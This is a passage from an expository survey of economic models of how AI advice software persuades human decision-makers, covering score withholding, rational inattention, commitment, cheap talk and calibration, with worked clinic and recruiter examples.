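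In this example, the thresholds are again spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and they vary from patient to patient, perhaps because patients feel differently about side effects. Without advice, the doctor says "yes" when the threshold is at most 0.5, which is 37.5% of the time. If the software stays silent after every "yes" and shows the score after every "no", she treats all of the first group and a quarter of the second. That is 53% of patients, well above the 40% the supplier can get from a common rule, even though she draws every inference correctly. The supplier learns from her "yes" that her threshold is low, so it withholds the score.

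She can defeat the rule by lying. If she enters "no" for every patient, she sees every score and treats 40%. Lying also works in the first example, where always entering "no" shows her every score of 0.6 or more and lets her infer that the rest are lower. Choosing what to enter is another form of the settings page, and the theorem of Kolotilin and colleagues applies to it. A rule based on provisional judgements gives the supplier extra power only over people who answer honestly. They may do so because they don't know the rule, or because a hospital keeps their provisional answers and uses them to judge their performance.

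### Different starting beliefs

Knowing an individual can also mean knowing what she believes before the software shows her anything. In the earlier clinic example, 30 of 100 patients are ill, the software detects illness without error, and the doctor treats when the probability of illness is at least 0.5. A doctor who correctly starts from 0.3 accepts recommendations to treat the 30 ill patients and 30 of the well ones.

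A doctor who thinks that only 20% of patients are ill would reject that rule, because after a recommendation to treat she would put the probability of illness at 0.37. She will follow the advice only if the supplier recommends treatment for at most a quarter of the well patients, along with all the ill ones, so she treats 47.5 patients per 100. A doctor who thinks that 40% are ill will follow the advice even if it recommends treatment for two thirds of the well patients, and she treats 77 per 100. If half the doctors hold each belief and the supplier can't tell them apart, its best single rule is the one that the more pessimistic doctors will follow, and every doctor treats 47.5 per 100. If it can tell them apart, the average is 62.

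The pessimist gains 0.06 per patient, whereas the doctor with the correct prior gained nothing. The optimist loses 0.08 compared with no software, even though she knows the software's rule and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The guarantee that advice can't leave a receiver worse off on average therefore assumes that she starts from the right probability.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people hold different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's posterior closer, on average, to his own prior. It seems to follow that a sender should keep quiet if the receiver is already more optimistic than the sender.

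Alonso and Câmara show that this is usually wrong. In a version of their example with a politician and a bureaucrat, the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from a policy, which may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. She expects a benefit of 1.1 and he expects 1.7, so she thinks a trial that revealed the benefit exactly would reduce his effort to 1.1 on average.

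But she can run a trial that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he considers a benefit of 2 five times as likely as a benefit of 1, and his effort rises to 1.83. He thinks the rise has a probability of 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, as before. She thinks it has a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average of 1.8. Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender can gain in this way for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three possible states and the receiver's action depends only on his expected value of the state.

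She expects to gain because she thinks he misjudges how likely each trial result is. If his probabilities are accurate, the trial leaves his average effort at 1.7. The model assumes that both sides agree on how the test works and disagree only about the state, so it doesn't cover a doctor who thinks the software exaggerates.

### Missed features and different interpretations

When software contradicts a doctor, she may wonder whether it noticed something she overlooked or weighed the same facts differently. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models both possibilities. Each case has two features, each present or absent. One is critical, meaning it reveals the state, and the other is noise. The doctor and the AI each look for both features, sometimes missing one that is present but never seeing one that is absent. Each also judges which feature is critical, and may be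 wrong. The doctor makes a provisional decision, sees the AI's recommendation, and then makes a final decision based on whether the state is more likely than not to hold.

Suppose she has decided "no" and the AI says "yes". If the AI shows that it found the feature she considers critical, which Li and colleagues call an attention difference, she always changes her mind. If it shows that it found only the feature she considers noise, which they call a comprehension difference, she changes her mind only if she is sufficiently unsure of her own judgement. If the AI gives no reasons, she has to work out the probability of each kind of difference, and the possibility that she missed something makes the recommendation more persuasive.

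The parameters behind one of Li and colleagues' graphs illustrate the size of the effect. The state holds in 24.7% of cases, and the noise feature is present in 23%. The doctor detects 81.9% of the features that are present and the AI detects 91.6%. The AI picks the right critical feature 77.5% of the time. Suppose the doctor does so 82% of the time, and has seen the feature she considers noise but not the one she considers critical. If the AI shows her that it relied on the feature she considers noise and also failed to find the other, she puts the probability of the state at 46% and keeps her answer of "no". If the AI only answers "yes", she thinks there is a 15% chance that it saw the feature she missed, which would mean that both features are present and the state is certain. This possibility raises her overall probability to 54%, and she changes her decision.

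This is pooling again, with reasons in place of scores. Showing the reasons only when the doctor missed something would fail if she knew the rule, since she would infer from their absence that she and the AI had only interpreted the case differently, and she would be back at 46%. To persuade her, the software has to withhold its reasons even when they would be conclusive. Li and colleagues also show that withholding reasons extends the AI's influence most among doctors who often miss features, because they are quicker to attribute a disagreement to an oversight.

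This makes the doctor less accurate. In about 85% of these disagreements the AI has found nothing that she missed, and she would do better to keep her "no". She can also lose information when the two agree. Both may say "no" even though the AI has detected a feature she considers critical, because the AI treats it as noise. If she saw the AI's reasons and her judgement were good enough, she would change to "yes".

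Li and colleagues argue that hiding the AI's reasons can nevertheless improve decisions if doctors care about looking competent. In their model, highly skilled doctors rely on their own interpretation, so less skilled doctors ignore good advice to resemble them. If the AI gives no reasons, the skilled doctors follow its advice too, and following it no longer marks anyone as unskilled. The argument assumes that doctors care about their reputation instead of the patient, and that the AI has better judgement than the less skilled doctors.

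They cite field evidence that fits the model. Lebovitz and co-authors reported in 2022 that radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer, where the main task is to spot a nodule, than for breast imaging, where more depends on interpretation. Clement and co-authors found in 2024 that clinicians followed recommendations for anti-rejection drugs more often when the software left out its explanations for individual cases. Neither finding isolates the mechanism, because lung and breast imaging differ in many ways, and people may comply with unexplained advice because they have less to argue with.

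The result also depends on the kind of mistake the doctor and the AI make. If they never missed a feature but sometimes saw one that was not there, the AI's claim to have found something would be weaker evidence than its judgement about which feature matters. Li and colleagues show that an AI that gives no reasons would then be less persuasive than one that does.

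## Advice that reduces people's own search for information

Advice can lead people to look for less evidence of their own, and they can then make worse decisions even if they weigh the advice correctly. A sender that wants good decisions may therefore have a reason to withhold advice even from such people.

A doctor who sees a risk score can still order a test, examine the patient again or read old records. Economists model how much of this she does with rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. In this theory, she applies Bayes' rule and takes the best action given her final belief, like the receivers in the earlier models. But she also decides how much to find out first, and she stops when learning more isn't worth the effort or expense.

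The theory usually makes the cost of a search proportional to the uncertainty it removes. It measures uncertainty by entropy, $H(\mu) = -\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\mu(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the probability of state $x$. Entropy is zero when the doctor is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. A search that starts from the belief $\mu$ and ends at the belief $\nu_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ costs

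$\lambda\left[H(\mu) - \sum_i \alpha_i H(\nu_i)\right],$

where $\lambda$ is the price of information. With two equally likely states the entropy is 0.69. A search that leaves her 90% sure of one state or the other reduces it to 0.33 and costs $0.37\lambda$. Certainty would cost $0.69\lambda$.

Decision quality is the average payoff from the final decisions, such as the benefit to patients. The doctor's net payoff is decision quality minus the cost of her search, and she chooses how much to search to maximize it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) examines how free advice affects decision quality when she chooses her search this way.

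### With two possible states

In their model, the advice arrives first and splits the doctor's prior into posteriors. At each posterior she can buy more information, which splits her belief again, before she acts. Let $G(\mu)$ be the decision quality she achieves if she starts her search from belief $\mu$. $G$ is the value curve of a sender that cares only about decision quality.

As with any value curve, no advice can lower the average payoff if $G$ is convex. If $G$ isn't convex, there are two beliefs for which a weighted average of $G$ is lower than $G$ at the corresponding belief between them. If a doctor starts at that middle belief, advice with two messages that lead to the outer beliefs makes the doctor's decisions worse on average.

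Chen and colleagues prove that $G$ is always convex when there are only two states. Suppose a patient is either ill or well, a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.455, so it is worthwhile for the doctor to search until she is 90% sure. If her initial belief that the patient is ill is between 0.1 and 0.9, she searches until it reaches one of those two numbers, and so decides correctly 90% of the time. Outside that range she decides at once. $G$ is therefore flat at 0.9 in the middle and rises to 1 at both ends.

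The general proof works the same way. Where the doctor doesn't search, $G$ is her payoff from acting at once, which is convex because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. Where she searches, $G$ is the straight line between the two beliefs at which she would stop. Replacing part of a convex curve with a straight line between two of its points leaves it convex.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or well, and the doctor gets advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Her search effort falls from 0.17 to 0.08 per patient, and she still decides correctly 90% of the time. A fall in effort therefore doesn't by itself show that advice did harm. The same applies to the German radiologists, who spent less time on mammograms that the software had tagged "normal".

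*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) presents an earlier model with two states, two actions and equal stakes. In this model, machine input always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase certain kinds of error and even the effort people spend. Suppose the same doctor has 2,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Without software she is 95% sure that each patient is well, so she examines and treats nobody, and 1,900 of her decisions are right. Now the software flags 200 patients, of whom 60 are ill. She examines those 200 and treats 50, including 5 who are well. She works harder and makes a new kind of mistake, but 1,940 of her decisions are right.

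### With three possible states

With three states, advice can lower decision quality. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a treatment helps low-risk patients a little and severely ill patients a lot, but harms those with a contraindication (a condition that makes the treatment dangerous). Not treating is worth 0, and the price of information is 1. The software identifies severe illness without error but tells the doctor only "severe" or "not severe".

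| State | Patients per 1,000 | Value of treating one | Treated without software | Treated with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

Without software, the doctor's decisions are worth 364 per 1,000 patients, and her search cost is 244, leaving a net payoff of 120. With the software, she treats the 100 severe patients. She neither examines nor treats the other 900, because two thirds of them have the contraindication. Her decisions are now worth 300, which is 17.6% less, but she has no search cost, so her net payoff rises to 300.

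She stops searching because her main reason to search was the chance of finding a severe case. With this cost formula, a doctor who would otherwise not treat searches only if the average of $e^{v/\lambda}$ over the states is above 1, where $v$ is the value of treating. The average is 2.85 at the prior, with severe cases contributing 2.01, and it falls to 0.94 after "not severe". The software gets treatment to 14 more severe patients and protects 9 from harm, but 133 low-risk patients miss a treatment that her own search would have led to.

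Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown" and show that small changes to the numbers would not remove the loss. Whether the sender should withhold the advice depends on what it counts. A sender that also counts the doctor's effort should show her the finding, because under entropy costs free advice never lowers her net payoff. She could still run the same tests, and on average they would take no more effort once the advice has removed some of the uncertainty. (This is not true of all cost formulas, and the paper includes an example in which advice lowers both decision quality and the net payoff.) A hospital that counts only patient outcomes would prefer that she had searched. The model leaves out what she does with the time she saves, and the hospital may gain overall if she spends it on other patients.

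Advice can also draw the doctor's attention to the wrong distinction. Chen and colleagues give an example with four triage categories, where correct sorting is worth 30 in each of three serious categories and 5 in a routine one, and search takes a lot of effort. Without advice, the doctor never files a case as routine, although 62% of cases are, because a lucky guess at a serious category is worth much more. When the advice raises the probability of "routine" to 70%, she files 85% of those cases as routine. Average decision quality falls slightly, from 4.59 to 4.57. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under entropy costs, advice cannot cause this harm in sorting tasks with at most three categories, or with any number of categories if the stakes are equal.

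### Why better advice can first hurt and then help

Suppose the software in the treatment example reports its finding about severity for a random share of patients and tells the doctor nothing about the others. As that share rises from zero to 100%, decision quality falls steadily from 364 to 300 per 1,000. Suppose the developer then improves the software so that it gives the complete diagnosis for a random share of patients and only "severe" or "not severe" for the rest. Decision quality is 600 per 1,000 for patients with a complete diagnosis, so overall quality rises with their share and returns to 364 when that share reaches 21%.

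Each step along this path makes the advice more informative in Blackwell's sense. Chen and colleagues prove that a path of this shape exists whenever some advice would harm decision quality. Weak advice can lead people to stop searching even when they would have learned more from the search. The harm to decision quality is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which is about the decision-maker's own payoff. The doctor's net payoff rises throughout, from 120 to 300 and then towards 600.

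Another of their examples has a safe option that pays 3 in every state and two other options that pay between −12 and 6. Without advice, decision quality is 5.36. A vague signal with two equally likely messages lowers it to 4.42, because after one of the messages the decision-maker usually settles for the safe option. Full information raises it to 5.72.

Making advice easier to understand can lower decision quality, just as making it more informative can. If interpreting the software's output takes the doctor more effort than finding out the same things herself, she ignores it, and decision quality in the treatment example stays at 364. If the developer redesigns the display so that she can read it without effort, decision quality falls to 300.

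### Persuading someone who can check

A receiver who can search for information herself is harder to mislead for a sender whose goals differ from hers. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) adds costly search to the standard persuasion model. It proves that the sender does best to tell the receiver enough that she never searches, because the sender could have told her anything she would have found.

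In the clinic where 30 of 100 patients are ill, the supplier got the doctor to treat 60 patients by raising her probability of illness to 0.5 for each of them. A doctor who examines patients until she is 90% sure would examine those 60 and treat only 30. The supplier therefore does best by recommending treatment only for groups in which 90% are ill. The doctor then treats 33 patients without examining anyone, and about 97 of her 100 decisions are right, compared with 70 if she could not examine patients.

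Easier search can also leave the receiver worse off. In an application in the same paper, sender and receiver agree on the direction of a decision, but the receiver goes to greater extremes than the sender wants as she becomes surer. The sender therefore blurs its information to hold her back. The easier her search becomes, the less the sender tells her, to keep her from investigating further. She never searches, so she ends up with less information. This harm requires a conflict of interest. Matysková and Montes find that with two states, two actions and shared goals, the sender should disclose everything.

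### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter judged whether 44 job applicants had mathematical ability above a certain level. The applications were built from an international survey of adult skills that had measured this ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters received a bonus for accuracy. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, which were practice, and judged the remaining 32 without feedback.

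Recruiters with any of the three AIs did better on average than recruiters with none, and those with the perfect AI did best. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI, and they spent more time and clicks on each application than any other group, including those without AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the 75% AI's advantage.

That advantage was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the simple count of right and wrong decisions. Part of the difference may therefore lie in how sure the recruiters were rather than in which applicants they chose. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than recruiters with no AI, but Dell'Acqua found the opposite.

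He explains the result with a two-state model in which a better AI can make decisions worse. Dell'Acqua's model differs from the one in Chen and colleagues in the cost of search. The recruiter pays a fixed fee to learn the right answer, and the fee is the same whether she starts out 50% or 90% sure. The table compares a fee of 0.15 with the flexible search of the doctor who stops at 90%, when both states are equally likely.

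| AI's accuracy | Flexible search: right decisions | Cost of search | Fixed fee: right decisions | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 0.17 | 100% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.15 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 95% | 0 |

If checking carries a fixed fee, people stop checking when an AI is right 90% of the time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The guarantee for two states therefore depends on the assumption that a search costs less when less uncertainty remains. That seems reasonable for someone who skims a file and can stop at any point, but less so for a laboratory test, which costs the same however sure the doctor already is.

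### Withholding the advice or changing it

In the treatment example, a sender that can detect only severe illness, and values only decision quality, should say nothing about it to a doctor who knows the rule. The payoffs and the cost formula imply that neither reporting the finding for only some patients nor blurring it would do better. But few hospitals would accept this policy, because the software would have no value and would hide diagnoses of severe illness it was certain of, leaving 14 severely ill patients in every 1,000 untreated.

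Other designs do better, as the table shows.

| What the software tells the doctor | Decision quality per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 364 |
| "Severe" or "not severe" | 300 |
| "Severe" or a blank screen, if she ignores what the blank means | 407 |
| "Contraindicated" or "not contraindicated" | 600 |
| The complete diagnosis | 600 |

If the software reported the contraindication instead of severity, she could treat everyone else without searching, and every patient would get the right decision. This is a reason to change what the software reports. Chen and colleagues similarly note in their conclusion that a designer who can choose any signal should reveal the state.

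A show-or-withhold rule that displays only "severe" works if the doctor infers nothing from a blank screen. She treats the 100 severe patients, and when the screen is blank she searches as if she had no software, so she still finds 133 of the low-risk patients. A doctor who knows the rule reads the blank screen as "not severe" and stops searching, which brings decision quality back to 300. Many people in the laboratory inferred too little from silence, so the rule might work for a while, but it would fail with the staff who understood it best.

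In this example, delaying the advice until the doctor has finished her own search doesn't help if she knows the advice is coming. Searching takes her at least as much effort before the advice as after it, and she wouldn't search after it, so she would wait. Delay helps only if something else makes her search, such as a hospital that requires and checks a provisional judgement.

Neither the recruiter experiment nor the theory closest to it supports withholding advice. Dell'Acqua compared AIs of different accuracy that always gave a recommendation, and the recruiters who received none did worst. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation in which a person must make an effort to learn which choice is best. When the organisation wants that effort, it is more likely to leave the decision to the person and to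 invest less in the AI's reliability, and it may adopt a biased AI. These are choices about who decides and which AI to build. An organisation that already has an accurate model could get a similar effect by adding errors to the model's advice, but this would mislead people whenever they didn't check.

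## When the rule is not binding or not understood

The limits on what a committed sender can achieve assume that the advice rule stays fixed, that the receiver knows the rule, that the software always follows it, and that the receiver draws the right conclusion from what she sees. With software, each of these assumptions can fail separately.

A supplier can change the cut-off in its code overnight. In the clinic where 30 of 100 patients are ill and the doctor treats when the probability of illness is at least 0.5, the supplier's best rule recommended treatment for all 30 ill patients and 30 well ones. Suppose an update raises the number of well patients recommended for treatment to 45 and nobody tells the doctor. She still takes a recommendation to mean a 0.5 probability of illness and treats 75 patients, of whom only 40% are ill. Her average payoff falls from 0 to −0.075, so she would do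 better without the software. Retraining can have the same effect unintentionally. The Korean cardiac-arrest software could keep its alert at a score of 90 while a new version of the model gave that score to a different group of patients.

Keeping the rule secret undermines commitment even if the code never changes. Feng and Tang point out that companies often treat their models as trade secrets, so users can't see how the models arrive at predictions. If the doctor can't observe the rule, the supplier can recommend treatment for more healthy patients without losing her trust, so it has an incentive to do so. A doctor who understands this will discount the recommendation just as she would if the supplier chose each message case by case.

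Alert software follows its rule exactly, except when a fault occurs, such as a broken data feed that leaves the screen blank. A chatbot instructed to promote a product is less predictable because it writes new text for each user. There is some experimental evidence on a separate question, whether people interpret a known rule correctly.

### Scores the doctor can check

Suppose the supplier can decide case by case whether to show a score, but any score it shows must be the true one. In the example with evenly spread scores and a threshold of 0.6, a committed supplier showed the scores below 0.2 and hid the rest, and the doctor treated the 80% of patients whose screens were blank. A supplier without commitment would hide the low scores too, because a blank screen would get those patients treated. The average hidden score would then be 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the doctor would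 stop treating patients with blank screens. To sell any treatments, the supplier has to show the scores of 0.6 and above, and the doctor treats 40% of patients, as she would under full disclosure.

If doctors' thresholds vary, so that any rise in their estimate brings more treatments, the supplier ends up showing every score. Doctors who see a blank screen start by assuming a score of 0.5, so the supplier gains by showing any score above 0.5. The scores behind blank screens then average 0.25, so the supplier gains by showing those above 0.25 as well, and this continues down to zero. Economists call this process unravelling, and the argument goes back to Grossman and Milgrom.

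The result needs several conditions besides truthful scores, including that the supplier gains from every rise in the doctor's estimate. If all doctors have a threshold of 0.4, the supplier can hide every score, because doctors who see a blank screen then estimate 0.5 and treat everyone. In a second consistent outcome, doctors refuse to treat without a score and the supplier shows all scores of 0.4 or more. Which occurs depends on how sceptical doctors are when they see no score.

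For the supplier to show every score, showing one must also cost nothing. Suppose doctors' thresholds for treating are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the share who treat equals their estimate. If showing a score costs the supplier 5% of what it gains from a treatment, it will hide scores below 0.1. Robert Verrecchia analysed such disclosure costs in 1983.

Finally, the doctor has to know that a score exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can survive if the sender sometimes has nothing to disclose. Suppose the software can't compute a score for a share $q$ of patients, because of missing data, and the screen looks the same as when the supplier hides one. With evenly spread scores and thresholds, the supplier hides the scores below

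$x = \dfrac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}},$

the point at which a score equals the average behind a blank screen. If data are missing for only 4% of patients, the supplier can hide the lowest sixth of the scores. At 25% it can hide the lowest third. A hospital could remove this excuse by requiring a separate message for "no score available", provided that it can check when the message is true.

When software reports several things about a patient, the doctor has more possible omissions to interpret. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory experiment, senders could disclose one attribute or two. With two, senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything left out, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

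### Messages that bind nobody

If the doctor can't check the messages and no rule binds the supplier, a supplier that earns a fee for each treatment would send "treat" for every patient. The doctor knows this, so she learns nothing from the message and treats nobody, and the supplier's treatments fall from 60 to zero.

An adviser can still convey some information if its goals are closer to those of the person it advises. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) studies software that knows the ideal decision in each case and a person who makes the final one. The paper first considers a person who responds to scores in a fixed way. A loan manager underweights high probabilities, so when the software reports a 0.8 chance that an applicant will repay, he acts as if it were 0.67. In the paper's formula, he responds to the square root of the odds, so he treats odds of 4 to 1 (a probability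 of 0.8) as 2 to 1. To get him to act on odds of 4 to 1, the software has to display odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

The same method can correct for a bias towards a group. In another of their examples, a judge is more lenient towards women than men. To get a decision of 0.4 for both, the software reports 0.27 for a female defendant and 0.64 for a male one. Control fails only if no score would lead the person to the decision the software aims at. The software can also learn how someone responds while still reporting truthful scores. In this model, varied data are enough if they include two cases that look the same to the person but received different scores.

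Xu and Dean assume that the software knows the right decision and that the person has no information of his own. But someone who seems to underweight a score may know something the software doesn't, and displaying 0.94 would override what he knows. Xu and Dean also worry about "accountability laundering", where the designer gets the decisions it wants and the person who nominally made them takes the blame.

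The person may also notice that the software is adjusting its scores to offset his bias. Suppose a judge thinks certain defendants deserve double the odds in the software's score. When the true score is 0.5, he decides 0.67. The software starts displaying 0.33 to correct for this, and he decides 0.5. Once he realises this, he multiplies the displayed odds by four and is back at 0.67. The software then displays 0.2, and after the next round 0.11. If both sides keep adjusting, the software ends up displaying almost 0 for nearly everyone and the scores lose their meaning.

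If each side anticipates the other's response, this race does not happen. The software reports only an interval that contains the true score, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and a hospital's software is designed to get each patient a number of monitoring hours equal to ten times their score. The doctor wants a fixed number of hours more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual hours and its target. The table shows the most informative advice possible in equilibrium.

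| Extra hours the doctor wants | Most bands the software can use | Cut-offs between bands | Doctor's typical error from not seeing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 1.3 hours |
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.8 hours |
| 2.5 or more | 1 | none | 2.9 hours |

In the third row, the doctor orders 4.5 hours for the low band and 9.5 for the high one. The hospital wants 7 hours for a patient who scores exactly 0.7, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the cut-off. With more bands, the hospital would gain by reporting a lower band than the true one for some patients, and the doctor would stop believing the labels. Less informative outcomes are also possible for any of these disagreements, including one in which the doctor ignores the software.

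Both sides would do better here if the hospital could commit. It would commit to showing every score, because the doctor adds her extra hour under any rule and blurring the score only adds errors. The hospital's average squared loss would be 1 instead of 4.1, and the doctor's would be zero. In the treatment example, commitment helped the supplier but not the doctor, but a receiver who shares most of the sender's aims may want the sender to be able to commit.

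### Partial commitment

A supplier's rule may bind it most of the time but not always. The model in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment covers these intermediate cases. The sender announces a rule, and with some probability the message comes from that rule. Otherwise the sender can choose a new rule after learning the state. The receiver sees the announced rule and the message, but not which rule produced the message.

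Suppose that messages in the clinic example cannot be checked and that 40% of cases escape the announced rule. In those cases the supplier recommends treatment for everyone, including 28 of the 70 well patients. The doctor accepts up to 30 well patients alongside the 30 ill ones, so the announced rule can add only two more well patients, but the total is still 60 treatments. If 45% of cases escape, the recommendations include at least 31.5 well patients, the probability of illness after a recommendation is at most 0.49, and the doctor treats nobody. The supplier therefore still gets all 60 treatments when up to about 43% of cases escape, but gets none if more do.

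Elliot Lipnowski, Doron Ravid and Denis Shishkin studied partial commitment more generally. They proved that a small loss of credibility can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff, and that the receiver can benefit when the sender is less credible.

The clinic illustrates such a benefit if the software can only show a true diagnosis or a blank screen. Suppose half of the cases escape the rule. The supplier hides the diagnosis of every well patient in those cases, so the patients with blank screens include at least 35 who are well and at most 30 who are ill. The doctor won't treat a patient whose screen is blank, so the supplier has to show her the diagnoses of the 30 ill patients. Her payoff rises from 0 under full commitment to the full 0.15. If the software could instead send messages she can't check, the same weak commitment would give her no information at all.

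Fréchette and colleagues found both patterns in the laboratory. As commitment grew stronger, senders conveyed more information if they could lie and less if they could not. Even under full commitment, senders who could lie conveyed less than those who could not, which commitment blindness could explain. Fréchette and colleagues conclude that making misreporting harder can be worthwhile even where commitment is strong. In one version of the experiment, they raised the receivers' action threshold, and senders shifted to more informative rules, as the theory predicts (*Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, 2022).

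A receiver may be able to check how often each message appears even if she can't check individual messages. Xiao Lin and Ce Liu call a rule credible if the sender couldn't gain by reassigning messages among cases while keeping their frequencies the same. The supplier's best rule in the clinic is credible. The supplier earns the same fees whichever 60 patients in 100 the software recommends for treatment, so it has no reason to reassign the recommendations. But if it earned more from treating well patients, perhaps because they have fewer complications, it would move the 60 recommendations to well patients. A doctor who expected this would ignore the recommendations, so a monthly count of them would not make the rule credible.

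### Track records instead of commitment

A doctor who uses the same software for years can compare its past scores with what happened. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies how much influence a sender keeps if the receiver relies on such checks instead of a binding rule. In each period the sender forecasts a state and the receiver checks the record so far. If the forecasts have been calibrated, within a margin that shrinks over time, he takes the new one at face value. If not, he ignores it and the sender incurs a penalty.

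They illustrate the test with rain. The true probability of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, a forecaster who reports these probabilities passes. So does one who groups some wet-day and dry-day cases together and says 60% or 40%, because it rains on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast. A forecaster who says 100% or 0% fails.

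Jain and Perchet prove that calibrated forecasts in the long run can be any mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones. The informed sender can therefore earn as much as a committed sender, but no more. The clinic software that displays only "0.5" and "0" will pass every calibration test, so the supplier sells 60 treatments without commitment. But the loan software that displays 0.94 for applicants who repay 80% of the time would fail.

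Jain and Perchet apply the result to a financial platform that predicts whether the market will be in its high or low state. The true probability of the high state is either 5% or 95%. The platform gains reputation from precise forecasts, but users spend more time on it when forecasts are vague. For some weights on these two aims, its best policy is to announce only 15% or 85%. When the truth is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the other time. The high state then occurs after 15% of the "15%" forecasts.

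The proof assumes that the process generating the states is stable, that the receiver always learns the true state afterwards, and that the penalty is large enough to outweigh any gain from failing the test. These assumptions may not hold in a clinic, where a doctor who treats a patient may never learn whether he was ill. Rare diseases also require very long records. In the German screening data, about 1 in 4,300 women with the "normal" tag had cancer, so a radiologist would have to read thousands of tagged examinations before she could expect to see one case. If the supplier updated its model every few months, much of the record would be obsolete before it was long enough to be useful.

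Passing a calibration test also doesn't prove that the forecaster knows anything. Jain and Perchet cite a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that someone with no knowledge of the process can produce calibrated forecasts. A calibration test on displayed scores doesn't cover blank screens, so to learn what a blank screen means without knowing the rule, a hospital would have to record outcomes for the patients whose scores the software withheld.

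Feng and Tang argue that calibration is a weaker and more realistic form of commitment. The sender can produce its predictions in any way it likes, as long as the calibration error stays within a set limit. The receiver doesn't need to know the prior or the sender's rule, or to apply Bayes' rule. A tighter limit can make the receiver worse off. In one of their examples, she does better when the sender may make some calibration errors than when it may make none.

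*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) uses a test tied more closely to decisions. The sender learns its predictor from past data, and for each action a receiver might take, the predictions that lead her to take it must match the outcomes on average. The clinic's doctor would need only two checks, one on the patients she treats and one on those she doesn't. The 60-patient limit would still hold, because at least half of the patients she treats would have to be ill. A doctor with a different treatment threshold would need the same checks on a different grouping of patients.

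People who learn from experience without any formal test can be easier to exploit. Jain and Perchet consider a receiver who responds to each label with whichever action has worked best after that label so far. In their example, the probability of the state is 20% in half of the periods and 80% in the others. For the first half of the game, the sender truthfully labels these periods "low" and "high", and then it swaps the labels. The overall frequency of the state after "low" rises slowly from 20%, so the receiver takes a while to react. Even then, he switches only to the action that suits a probability between 25% and 50%, although the true probability after "low" is now 80%.

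The sender averages about 2.5 per period in this example, compared with 2 for a committed sender facing a Bayesian receiver. The receiver earns 6.4 per period before the swap and about 3.6 after it, when ignoring the forecasts would earn him 5. Over the whole game he averages about 5, so his later losses cancel his gains from the early good advice. A software update that changed the meaning of a familiar label would harm an experienced user in the same way, whether or not the supplier intended it. Users could protect themselves by giving more weight to recent cases or by starting a new record after each update.

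### How people respond to a rule they know

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested whether people interpret a rule correctly when they know it exactly. They recruited 400 online workers, who each answered 20 questions about two urns. The workers knew the probability that the computer had chosen each urn and the share of red and blue balls in both. They saw the colour of one ball drawn from the chosen urn and guessed which urn it was, earning a three-cent bonus for each correct answer. The ball's colour represented the signal, and the contents of the urns represented the advice rule.

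The prior probability of urn X was 0.4 for one group and 0.2 for the other. Tang and Ho chose the contents of the urns so that a red ball led to the same posteriors in both groups. For example, if urn X contains only red balls, drawing a red ball raises the probability of X to 0.5 when the prior is 0.4 and 67% of the balls in Y are red, or when the prior is 0.2 and 25% are red. Bayesian workers would have made the same choices in both groups, but the two groups chose differently. The share who guessed X also rose gradually with the posterior instead of jumping at 0.5.

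For a sender who wants people to choose X, the best rule in theory with a prior of 0.4 produces a red ball 80% of the time, and a red ball leads to a posterior of 0.5. In the experiment, the best rule for the group with that prior led to a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. It produced red balls less often, but people followed the stronger signal more reliably. In the clinic, a supplier aiming for a posterior of 0.65 would recommend treatment for only 46 patients, and a doctor who followed the advice would gain about 0.07 per patient instead of nothing.

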